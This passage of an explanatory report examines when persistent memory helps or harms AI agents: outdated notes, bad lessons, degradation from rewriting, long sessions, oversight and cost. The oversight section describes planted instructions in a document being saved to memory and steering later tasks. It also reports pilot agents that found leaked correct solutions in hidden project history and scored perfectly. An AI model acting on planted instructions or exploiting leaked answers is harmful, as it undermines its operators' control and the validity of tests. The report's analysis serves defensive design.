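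Some of the changes affected only the meaning of a number, such as whether priority 1 is the highest or the lowest, and the documentation didn't explain it. Agents with no experience of the service succeeded in 63% of the tasks these changes affected. Agents with experience of the current version always succeeded, while those with experience from before the change succeeded in 23%. Experience had stopped the agents from checking, and at most 6% of experienced agents searched the documentation before acting, whether or not their experience was still valid. Experience from ten earlier tasks did more harm than experience from one.

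The failure occurred with conversation history, memory files, retrieved notes and saved scripts, though retrieved notes did less damage than full conversation history. The researchers then tried several repairs on agents whose conversation history contained outdated experience.

| Repair | Success, complete documentation | Success, incomplete documentation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 23% |
| Notice that the service has changed | 50% | – |
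| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | – |
| The same instruction next to the request | 99% | 25% |
| Instruction to read back the stored result and correct it | 91% | 69% |

Reading back the result was the only fix that worked in both cases, but it more than doubled the number of model calls. Labelling notes with the service's version helped only a little, so dating entries is probably not enough unless the harness also uses the dates, for instance by making the agent recheck entries after a month. The services were small, most of the models were fast and inexpensive, and the changes caused no error messages, whereas a service that rejected unknown fields would have alerted the agent.

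Correcting one entry may also leave others wrong. If the retailer's memory also has a note to treat any average below 100 as a mistake, that note becomes wrong along with the one about cents. *A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (2026) describes a memory that links each entry to those that depend on it and revises them together. Adding this step to Mem0 raised its score for identifying the affected entries by 13.8 points.

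### Lessons drawn from one case

Some lessons are misleading from the start. *Hippo* (2026) gives an example from GitLab, a site for software projects. The task was to list the projects with more than 100 stars to which the user had contributed, and there were none. The system stored the lesson that the agent should answer "N/A" if no project exceeded the threshold. The lesson is true, but it gives the agent an answer without explaining how to find it. On three related tasks, the agent retrieved the lesson and answered "N/A" in all eight attempts at each, although matching projects existed.

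The researchers then stopped showing the correct answer to the model that writes the lessons, and excluded successes that came from luck. The new lesson was to sort the user's projects by stars and check the counts, and the agent succeeded in all 24 attempts. Because they made both changes at once, it is unclear which one mattered.

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had an agent write a lesson after each task, then measured the lesson's effect on similar tasks, on tasks that only looked similar, and on tasks the agent could already solve. Many lessons improved performance on the similar tasks but hurt it on those that only looked similar. Broadly worded lessons did the most harm, and narrowing their scope often removed the harm while keeping the benefit.

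Their repair tests each lesson on a temporary copy of the agent. The system stores the lesson only if it improves the similar tasks by a minimum amount, rarely fails on the look-alikes, and does little harm to the agent's performance on tasks it already solves. Only 3.6% of the lessons stored this way were harmful. The method needs tasks that a program can score. The retailer has none, but a few hand-checked reports might be enough to reject the worst lessons.

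Waiting for more evidence makes a rule safer while conditions stay the same but slower to correct when they change. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found this in simulated trading. On similar new tasks, a memory that stored rules from single cases scored 0.46 points below an agent that learned nothing, while one that combined several cases scored only 0.04 below it. But when the market's behaviour changed, the single-case memory adapted much better.

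An agent can also mistake its own error for good practice. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated customer requests and had human judges read the stored lessons. When an agent reflected on its own run, 22% of its lessons endorsed something it had done wrong. This fell to 5% when two different models attempted each task, a third wrote the lessons, and the researchers kept only those that both of the first two approved. The approval step rejected 88% of the incorrect lessons, but also 18% of the correct ones. In selected cases where a search had returned a confirmed bad lesson, the agent repeated the error less often after the researchers removed or corrected the lesson. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) also found that agents blamed failures on the wrong cause, though stronger models generally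 did so less often.

A bad lesson may come back after it is deleted. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) point out in *More Memory, Worse Agents* that a wrong rule shapes the agent's later runs, and the records of those runs then become evidence for new rules. If the retailer's agent spends ten weeks following a false note that prices are in dollars, its logs will contain ten reports with that mistake, and a model summarising those logs may write the note again.

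Their design keeps the records of past runs but no rules. For each task, the system decides whether to write guidance from the relevant records, and it discards any guidance afterwards. Averaged over three models and three simulated environments, it solved 60% of new tasks, compared with 53% for an agent that retrieved raw records, 49% for one that retrieved stored rules and 41% for one with no memory. These figures don't isolate the effect of the cycle of errors, because the system also learned when guidance was worth writing. The researchers did find that new rules tended to resemble old ones, as expected if the cycle occurs. Errors can still affect later guidance indirectly, because the system keeps the records of bad runs.

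### Detail lost in rewriting

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the shopping agent that got worse as its memory grew. In the paper's clearest experiment, GPT-5.4 solved all 19 ARC-AGI puzzles in a set without memory. It then received the correct solutions and updated its notes after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When it instead wrote its notes from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle after 50 rounds. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated updating caused the decline.

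Stronger models had the same problem. With each of four models, a coding agent with full control over its memory improved at first and then got worse. With GPT-5.5, accuracy was 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. With Claude Sonnet 5, it peaked at 58% and fell to 48%, still above the 40% without memory.

The researchers also restricted what GPT-5.4 could do when it updated its notes, to find out which part of the process did the damage.

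| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing notes | 43.2% |
| Only adds notes | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes, but can't edit them | 64.0% |
| Only adds notes, without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original records and writes no notes | 76.6% |

The model loses some information when it first summarises a run. Earlier notes then bias later ones, and editing the notes makes these problems worse. The faulty notes had combined different kinds of puzzle or lost the conditions under which a rule applied.

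Rewriting notes can also erase a recent warning within a single task. *AMBER* (2026) reports that when a web agent replaced its notes at every step, feedback from a rejected action remained in them five steps later in only 0.8% of runs. After a first rejection, this agent repeated the invalid action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for an agent that only added notes.

The safest fix is to keep the original records, so that a model can check a doubtful note against them, as Claude did with the wrong note about Mt. Moon. Zhang and colleagues also advise against consolidating after every task. They concede that raw records aren't enough on their own, because they grow without limit and are hard to combine.

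### Sessions that are never reset

An agent that keeps its full history in one long session doesn't need to write notes, and this approach did well in Continual Learning Bench, where agents could learn from the problems. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) tested it on ordinary tasks not designed for learning. One set involved email, calendars and contacts, and the other consisted of real software issues. Agents solved up to 20 or 40 tasks in one session, and the researchers compared each result with a fresh start on the same task.

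On average, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same with or without memory, while DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 5.9 points lower with it. But results became less consistent with memory in eight of nine combinations of model and task set. On the software issues, GPT-5.4's average success rate fell by only 0.2 points, while the share of issues it solved in all three attempts fell by 7.6 points.

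Memory can make an agent less consistent without changing its average success rate. Suppose an agent without memory solves one task in all three attempts and another in none. If, with memory, it solves the first task in two of three attempts and the second in one, its average is still 50%, but it no longer solves any task every time. For a recurring task such as a weekly report, that consistency may matter more than the average.

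Agents in long sessions explored less and reused more, including their own shortcuts. One wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130, then reused it in later tasks without checking whether there were more contacts. Across 1,574 runs, tasks whose scripts had a fixed limit of this kind succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for tasks whose scripts checked that they had everything. The comparison wasn't randomized, so other differences may explain part of the gap.

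On the software issues, all three models did worse with a million-token context window than with a 200,000-token one. A very small window also lowered accuracy, because the harness had to summarise more often.

The remedy that Froger and colleagues propose is to train models in long sessions before release. Their method, sequential reinforcement learning, starts from a saved session of about 100,000 tokens, complete with earlier mistakes, and has the model continue with six more tasks. If r is a task's own score, the reward for task i is

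Rᵢ = 0.85 rᵢ + 0.15 × (average r of the later tasks)

so the model also gains from leaving things in good order. The last task counts only its own score. They trained a model with 30 billion weights on assistant tasks and then tested it on the software issues, a kind of work that this training didn't include.

| Training | Solved from a fresh start | Solved in one long session |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 25.6% |
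| Separate tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% |
| Separate tasks, each after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% |
| Six tasks in a row after a long history | 48.0% | 42.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from practice with long histories. Training on six tasks in a row added little accuracy but cut output tokens by 21–41%. The trained model also ran more tests on its code in long sessions. Froger and colleagues tried the method on only one model, and a six-point gap remained.

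### What memory means for oversight

Developers test an agent before release, but its memory keeps changing afterwards. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, explains why this weakens the usual safety argument. If an agent forgets everything between tasks, its developers can examine each task separately and consider the agent well behaved if the prompt is clean and the tool calls are authorised. Once stored information can influence or authorise later actions, a clean prompt is no longer enough.

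In the earlier formula for an agent with a frozen model, behaviour depends on the memory Mₜ as well as the weights. The developer tested the agent with an empty or early memory, but each customer's memory then develops differently. Such tests can miss behaviour that appears only as memory builds up. In a pilot by Froger and colleagues, a misconfigured test environment left the correct solutions in a hidden part of the project's history. Agents in a continuing session found them during the early tasks and reached 100% success by the third. Agents that started fresh each time never did, because every reset erased what they had discovered.

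An operator can save a copy of the memory at intervals and rerun the tests with it, as Lin and colleagues did in their trading experiment. If the agent has got worse, the operator can restore the last version that passed. But restoring the memory doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email. Ding and colleagues found that researchers pay much more attention to storing and retrieving information than to recovering from bad entries.

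Memory can also carry harmful text from one session to another. If an agent reads a document with planted instructions and saves them as a note, the instructions can influence a task weeks later, when the document is no longer in the prompt. A filter on the current request won't catch them. Recording where each entry came from would let the harness treat outside text as information to check, never as permission to act. Giving most agents read-only access to a shared store limits which ones can alter it.

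The same persistence creates privacy risks. An agent that serves several customers could reveal one customer's details to another unless the harness restricts each entry to the people entitled to it. Deleting an entry is not always enough, because its details may survive in a summary or lesson that a model wrote from it. The links between entries that help with outdated facts would also show which other entries to delete.

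Text memory has an advantage over changed weights because people can read and edit it. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes agents that explored a simulated island for 30 hours and kept notes. Some recorded false beliefs, such as that they had to throw towers into place instead of setting them down. The researchers copied three agents, erased every mention of one belief or technique from each copy's notes, and compared the copies with the originals. Nobody can yet remove a single belief from a model's weights so simply. Zhang and colleagues improved the shopping agent by deleting one entry that had kept it clicking "Next" instead of buying anything.

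Reading the notes is practical for a short file like the retailer's, but much less so for a store with thousands of entries. Some bad entries also look harmless. A reviewer could have approved the GitLab memory's lesson about answering "N/A", because the sentence was true.

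## When does persistent memory pay for itself?

Persistent memory pays for itself when it saves more on later runs than it costs to build, search and correct, including the cost of any mistakes it causes. Most of the saving comes from not having to work out again how to do a task, so memory saves the most on tasks that are expensive to figure out and recur often.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a run costs C without memory, and the agent does n more runs once the memory exists. With memory, every run costs an additional r for finding and reading the notes. With probability h, a useful note reaches the agent and saves s. With probability w, a wrong note reaches it and costs p. Building and checking the memory costs B once, and keeping it correct costs M over the whole period. The stateless agent spends nC, so memory is cheaper if

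n(C + r − hs + wp) + B + M < nC

C cancels, which leaves

n(hs − wp − r) > B + M

The average net saving per run is hs − wp − r. If it is positive, memory pays for itself after (B + M) / (hs − wp − r) runs. If it is negative, every additional run increases the loss.

The illustrative 50-call run from the section on costs came to $2.65 at Claude Fable 5.2's prices with caching, and a 20-call run came to $0.99. A note that shortens the run from 50 calls to 20 therefore saves $1.66 (s). Reading a 1,000-token note throughout the shorter run adds about 1.4 cents (r). Writing the note in one extra call at the end of the first run costs about 8 cents.

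People's time costs more. Suppose an employee on $40 an hour spends 15 minutes checking the note against the raw data, then repeats the check three times during the year. Then B is $10.08 and M is $30. If the employee needs half an hour to find and fix a report ruined by a wrong note, p is $20. The table applies these invented figures to one year of reports after the first.

| | n | h | w | Net saving per run | Total saving | B + M | Pays? |
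|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly report | 51 | 0.95 | 0.01 | $1.36 | $70 | $40 | Yes, after 30 runs |
| Monthly report | 11 | 0.95 | 0.01 | $1.36 | $15 | $40 | No |
| Weekly report, poor search | 51 | 0.26 | 0.01 | $0.22 | $11 | $40 | No |
| Weekly report, unstable database | 51 | 0.90 | 0.10 | −$0.52 | −$27 | $40 | Never |

Memory for the monthly report wouldn't pay for itself in later years either, because it saves about $4 a quarter and the quarterly check costs $10. The poor search finds the right note 26% of the time, which is the rate at which one harness listed the right rule in Continual-ARC.

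A note can also prevent mistakes that a fresh run would make. If a fresh run got the prices wrong one week in twenty and the note always prevented this, s would rise by $1, which would not change any of the four verdicts.

Without the employee's checks, the weekly note would pay for itself on its first return, but wrong entries would probably be more common. The rule shows how many the retailer can tolerate:

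w < (hs − r) / p

For the weekly report, this limit is about 8%. If someone orders stock based on the report and a mistake costs $200, the limit falls below 1%.

### Measured savings and losses

Published savings per run vary widely. *How Much Skill Orchestration Can LLM Agents Compile Away?* (2026) reports that, across 87 tasks, runs with a compact record of earlier work cost 82% less than first runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% less with Claude Opus 4.8, with no clear change in quality. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), an agent that wrote its own skills as it worked on ServiceNow, a business software platform, cost 43.7% less per task than one that started fresh. It checked its skills folder in one or two calls, so its r was small. It wrote most of its skills in the first third of the tasks. The agent went through the tasks only once, and a different order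 could have changed the saving.

Memory saves the most money where discovery costs the most. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) tested memory in six simulated workplaces. In the most expensive one, the agent without memory made 71.6 tool calls and a run cost $54.30. The systems with an indexed memory made fewer than 20 calls, and a run cost $7 to $9. Savings of that size on a single returning run would pay for the retailer's whole year of checks. These figures cover only the agent that does the task, so the cost of maintaining the memory is extra.

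Memory can raise the cost of each run but lower the cost of each solved task, because more runs succeed. *Memorix* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses in advance which files an agent should read for a project and reuses the selection. On 99 software tasks, it cost 9.9 cents per task and solved 64.6% of them, while an agent without memory cost 8.9 cents per task and solved 44.4%. A solved task therefore cost about 15 cents with Memorix and 20 cents without memory. Among other memory systems, Mem0 cost 49.8 cents per task, and MemOS, which processes its material much more heavily, cost $9.94. The comparison comes from Memorix's own developers.

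*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) measured this second kind of benefit directly. The agents had to use facts from earlier sessions, such as an agreed refund, and never succeeded without memory. Mishra and Mishra divided the extra cost of memory by the extra success to find the minimum task value that makes memory worthwhile. For customer support, that minimum was about 0.02 cents with a store of facts and about four times as much when replaying the full history.

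The same experiment shows why h has to count use as well as retrieval. When a fact had changed and a similarity search returned the latest value, the agent acted on it in only 30 of 55 cases. If the search finds the right entry 80% of the time and the agent uses 55% of the entries it finds, h is 0.44.

Zhang and colleagues also provide a measure of the harm a wrong memory can do. They gave agents documentation for a programming library and varied which version it described.

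| Library | Right version | No documents | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matplotlib | 65.9% | 58.7% | 52.7% |
| Torch | 75.6% | 71.1% | 37.8% |

On Torch, documents for the right version added 4.5 points and documents for the wrong version took away 33.3, so documents help on average only if fewer than about 12% of them are for the wrong version. On Matplotlib, the limit is about 55%. The same mix of versions in a store could therefore help with one library and hurt with the other.

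### What it costs to build a memory

Omri and colleagues measured where ten memory systems use computing. They gave the systems five histories of about 360,000 tokens each and asked 60 questions about each history. One system keeps the whole history in the prompt. Two index the raw text without a language model, by keywords (the BM25 method) or by similarity. Four use a model to extract facts, summaries or a graph of relations, and three let the model decide what to write and when.

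Memory makes questions much quicker to answer. With an OpenAI model, Mem0 took less than 0.1 seconds per question, compared with about 38 seconds using the full history. Most of the compute goes into building the memory. The next table shows totals for building all five memories and answering the 300 questions with the open model Qwen3-32B on one GPU.

| System | How it builds the memory | Right answers | Total time | Energy per right answer |
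|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Keyword index | 47.0% | 16 minutes | 4 kJ |
| Similarity search | Vectors for pieces of raw text | 39.8% | 14 minutes | 4 kJ |
| HippoRAG v2 | Model extracts a graph, in large batches | 44.3% | 44 minutes | 10 kJ |
| GraphRAG | Model extracts a graph | 46.0% | 1.8 hours | 15 kJ |
| Mem0 | Model extracts facts and compares them with old ones | 32.0% | 4.0 hours | 51 kJ |
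| A-Mem | Model links and rewrites notes | 42.7% | 11.8 hours | 116 kJ |
| Letta | Model manages the memory with tool calls | 27.7% | 14.4 hours | 186 kJ |

Systems that keep revising their memory shift the most time and energy into building it. Letta spent about 13 of its 14 hours on this step. For one history, building Mem0's memory took nine times the energy that BM25 used to index the text and answer all 60 questions. Even if Mem0 used no energy to answer questions, it would need about 540 questions per history to break even with BM25 on energy, and it answered fewer questions correctly than BM25.

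BM25 also came first on a wider set of tasks, but many of these reward exact matches. In the harder categories, its lead over the systems that extract structure narrowed or reversed. All of these tests consist of questions about a text, so they measure B and r fairly well but provide little evidence about the saving s on a task that an agent repeats.

Building a memory is mostly reading, with only 4.6% of the tokens in a typical system being output, so a smaller model can often do the job. When Omri and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a model of 1.7 billion weights for this step, GraphRAG's accuracy stayed around 47–48%. MIRIX, whose parts communicate through strictly formatted tool calls, failed completely with the small model. An operator who uses a smaller model to lower B therefore has to test the memory it produces.

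M can also grow over time. As one user's history grew from 64,000 to about a million tokens, the cost of Letta, A-Mem and MIRIX rose faster than the history, because the model had to search and reassess a larger store for each new piece of text. None of the ten systems removes old material by default.

Some published token counts for building a memory include work that would happen anyway. In *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026), an agent used 4.9 million tokens to build a collection of skills for a catapult puzzle, less than half of what two other memory methods used. Writing and revising the skills took only about 5% of these tokens. The rest went into practice attempts, which an agent in regular use would make as part of its job.

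Other comparisons omit the tokens used to build the memory. Borro, Macarini and colleagues (2026) report in *Memori* that their company's product adds 1,294 tokens to the prompt for each question, compared with 26,031 for the full conversation. Accuracy was 81.95% with the product and 87.52% with the full conversation. The token count excludes the model calls that turned the conversation into facts and summaries. Borro and colleagues also took the figures for rival systems from earlier papers instead of running those systems themselves. Their headline saving of 67% is against Zep, the rival that adds the most tokens, and the saving against Mem0 is 27%.

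Mishra and Mishra's tests suggest how much this omission can matter. Their first fact store extracted facts with hand-written patterns, which cost nothing to run, and gained about 17,300 points of success per extra dollar in customer support. When they used a language model to extract the facts and included the cost of its calls, the figure fell to 4,839.

### Memory compared with a long conversation

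An agent that keeps its whole conversation has already stored everything, so for such an agent the choice is between paying to condense the history and paying to re-read it. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, worked this out for Mem0 and a conversation of about 100,000 tokens, using GPT-5 mini and a 90% discount on cached input. Over N questions,

memory = write + N × read

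full history = first question + (N − 1) × cached question

Writing the memory cost 4.4 cents, and each read from it cost 0.13 cents. Using the full history instead, the first question cost 2.65 cents and each later one about 0.36 cents. Memory became cheaper at about ten questions, and at 20 it had saved 26%.

But Mem0 answered only 49.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 82.4% for the full history. Per correct answer, the full history was still cheaper at 20 questions, and on these figures Mem0 becomes cheaper only at about 37.

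If the questions come a week apart, however, the cache expires between them, and each question over the full history costs the full 2.65 cents. Memory is then cheaper by the second question, and cheaper per correct answer by about the third or fourth. A condensed memory therefore pays for itself much sooner in a weekly task than in a conversation, provided it keeps the facts the task needs. That is easier with three lines about table names and cents than with everything a user has said in 100,000 tokens.

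### Which memory work delays the user

Searching memory and writing notes during the task add to the user's wait, but other memory work can run after the agent delivers its result. In the 50-call example, skipping 30 calls saves 300 seconds of decoding. Writing a 1,000-token note takes about 20 seconds, and the agent can do it after finishing the report.

Omri and colleagues separate energy from delay because building memory in the background hides the wait but uses the same energy. Background construction also works only if the memory is ready before the next task needs it. In one experiment, related sessions started five seconds apart. Storing a session took about a thousandth of a second with BM25. With Mem0 or MIRIX, it took around ten seconds and occasionally more than 100. The slower systems either made the next session wait or let it start with an outdated memory. The retailer's agent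 has a week to store its notes, while an assistant handling a rapid series of requests may have seconds.

Background work can still slow users down if it runs on the same hardware that handles their questions. Building memory involves sending long texts to the model, and a large job can hold up a short question that arrives at the same moment. Omri and colleagues recommend limiting or postponing such jobs when people are waiting.

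An agent has to search its memory before it can answer, so the search adds to the user's wait. On identical hardware, the time before an answer began ranged from about 0.1 seconds with Mem0 to 22.6 seconds with SimpleMem, which plans its search and then reflects on the results. Systems that let a model decide how long to keep searching were also less predictable. The slowest 5% of answers took at least 3.9 times as long as a typical one with Letta, compared with at least 1.3 times with BM25. An extra 20 seconds hardly matters for a report that takes several minutes, but it would be too long a wait in a phone call.

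### What companies say about deployed memory

When Anthropic launched dreaming in May 2026, it reported that completion rates had risen about sixfold in tests run by Harvey, the legal AI company. The agents had remembered workarounds for particular file types and tools. These workarounds take effort to rediscover and stay valid for a while, so a large gain is plausible.

The announcement doesn't give the completion rate before or after, the number of tasks, or the basis for comparison. Since no rate can exceed 100%, the agents must have started at about 17% or lower. Agents that fail this often may be stuck on a few recurring obstacles, and removing one could help with many tasks. An agent that already completes 80% of its tasks has no room for a similar gain. If Harvey also changed its model or its instructions between the two measurements, part of the improvement may have come from that.

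Another customer, Wisedocs, reviews documents 50% faster, but Anthropic credits this to a different feature, in which a separate grader checks the agent's work. The list also comes from a product launch, where a company has little reason to include customers who saw no improvement.

A company can measure the effect of memory by turning it off in a random share of runs while keeping the model, instructions and kind of task the same. Lorica recommends tracking accuracy, cost and how often a person has to step in. Given how much Smékal found identical runs to vary, a drop in cost as large as $2.65 to $0.99 would be visible after a few runs with memory and a few without.

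### Matching the design to the work

The value of n depends on how often the task recurs. Counting repeated tasks in an agent's logs gives a biased estimate, according to *Activity Frames* (2026), because the logs contain only work that somebody gave the agent and that it completed. The better measure is how often the person's own work repeats, whether or not an agent can do it yet.

Both h and s depend on how similar the tasks are. If only the data change, the agent can run a saved program and skip nearly all the reasoning. If the questions differ but the environment stays the same, the agent can still use notes to avoid exploring it again. Tasks that share only a general type, like the new rules in Continual-ARC, offer little to reuse.

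Checkable results reduce w, because an agent or a program can reject a bad entry before storing it. If only a person can judge the result, that person's time becomes part of B. Developers using Dreaming in Claude Managed Agents can let it update the memory automatically or review its changes first.

Drift raises both w and M. Omri and colleagues recommend expensive construction when a system will answer many questions about a stable history, and a cheap index when new material arrives constantly and questions are few.

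| Kind of work | Recurs | Alike | Checkable | Drift | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly report from one database | Often | Almost identical | With a sample of raw data | Slow | Saved program with checks on its output, and short notes for exceptions |
| Bug fixes in one software project | Often | Same code, different bugs | Yes, by tests | Moderate | Short file of notes, with documents matched to the installed versions |
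| Questions about past decisions | Occasionally | Varied | Against the original records | Constant additions | Searchable raw records |
| Bookings through a changing service | Often | Similar | By reading back the result | Fast | Current documentation and a check of each result, with few stored procedures |
| One unusual research question | Once | – | Varies | – | No memory |

These are starting points based on the experiments so far, most of which used small or artificial tasks. A project can also move between rows, for example if the retailer starts changing its price units every month.

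### When to stay stateless

A task that won't recur has n = 0, so any effort spent remembering it is wasted. Memory also uses more tokens than it saves when the agent has little to discover. *Towards Autonomous Memory Agents* (2026), whose tests include competition mathematics, found that every memory system it compared used more tokens than the agent without memory. A mathematics problem comes with everything needed to solve it, so reading notes adds tokens without saving any exploration. The notes may still improve the answers, but only that improvement would justify the extra tokens.

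Some tasks, such as screening applications or running regression tests, require the agent to treat the same request the same way in March and June. The agent's answers vary at random even without memory, but a changing memory could also shift them systematically between the two dates.

Small differences in what the model reads can change its behavior. Zhang and colleagues renamed a file of rules from CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md, a name that Claude Code ignores. For three of the nine rules they tested, compliance fell from four runs in four to none. Nobody can diagnose such a failure without a record of what the agent read. Memorix keeps old versions of the files and gives each selection an identifier, so an operator can restore the exact memory used in a run. An agent with a frozen, versioned memory like this doesn't learn between updates, but it keeps much of the saving on repeated tasks.

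Reviewers have a different reason to start without memory. The grader that Anthropic offers alongside dreaming works in its own context window so that the agent's reasoning doesn't influence it. If the grader read the agent's notes, a false note about dollars could lead the agent to write a wrong report and the grader to approve it.

A strict privacy rule against keeping a client's data after a task also forbids notes about that client, however useful they would be.

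A rule about who holds the data is easier to satisfy. Anthropic's memory tool keeps its files on the developer's own systems, and customers with a zero-retention agreement can use it without Anthropic keeping the data after each response. The retailer could then keep its note about cents on its own computer, but it would still have to decide who else may read the file and when to delete it.
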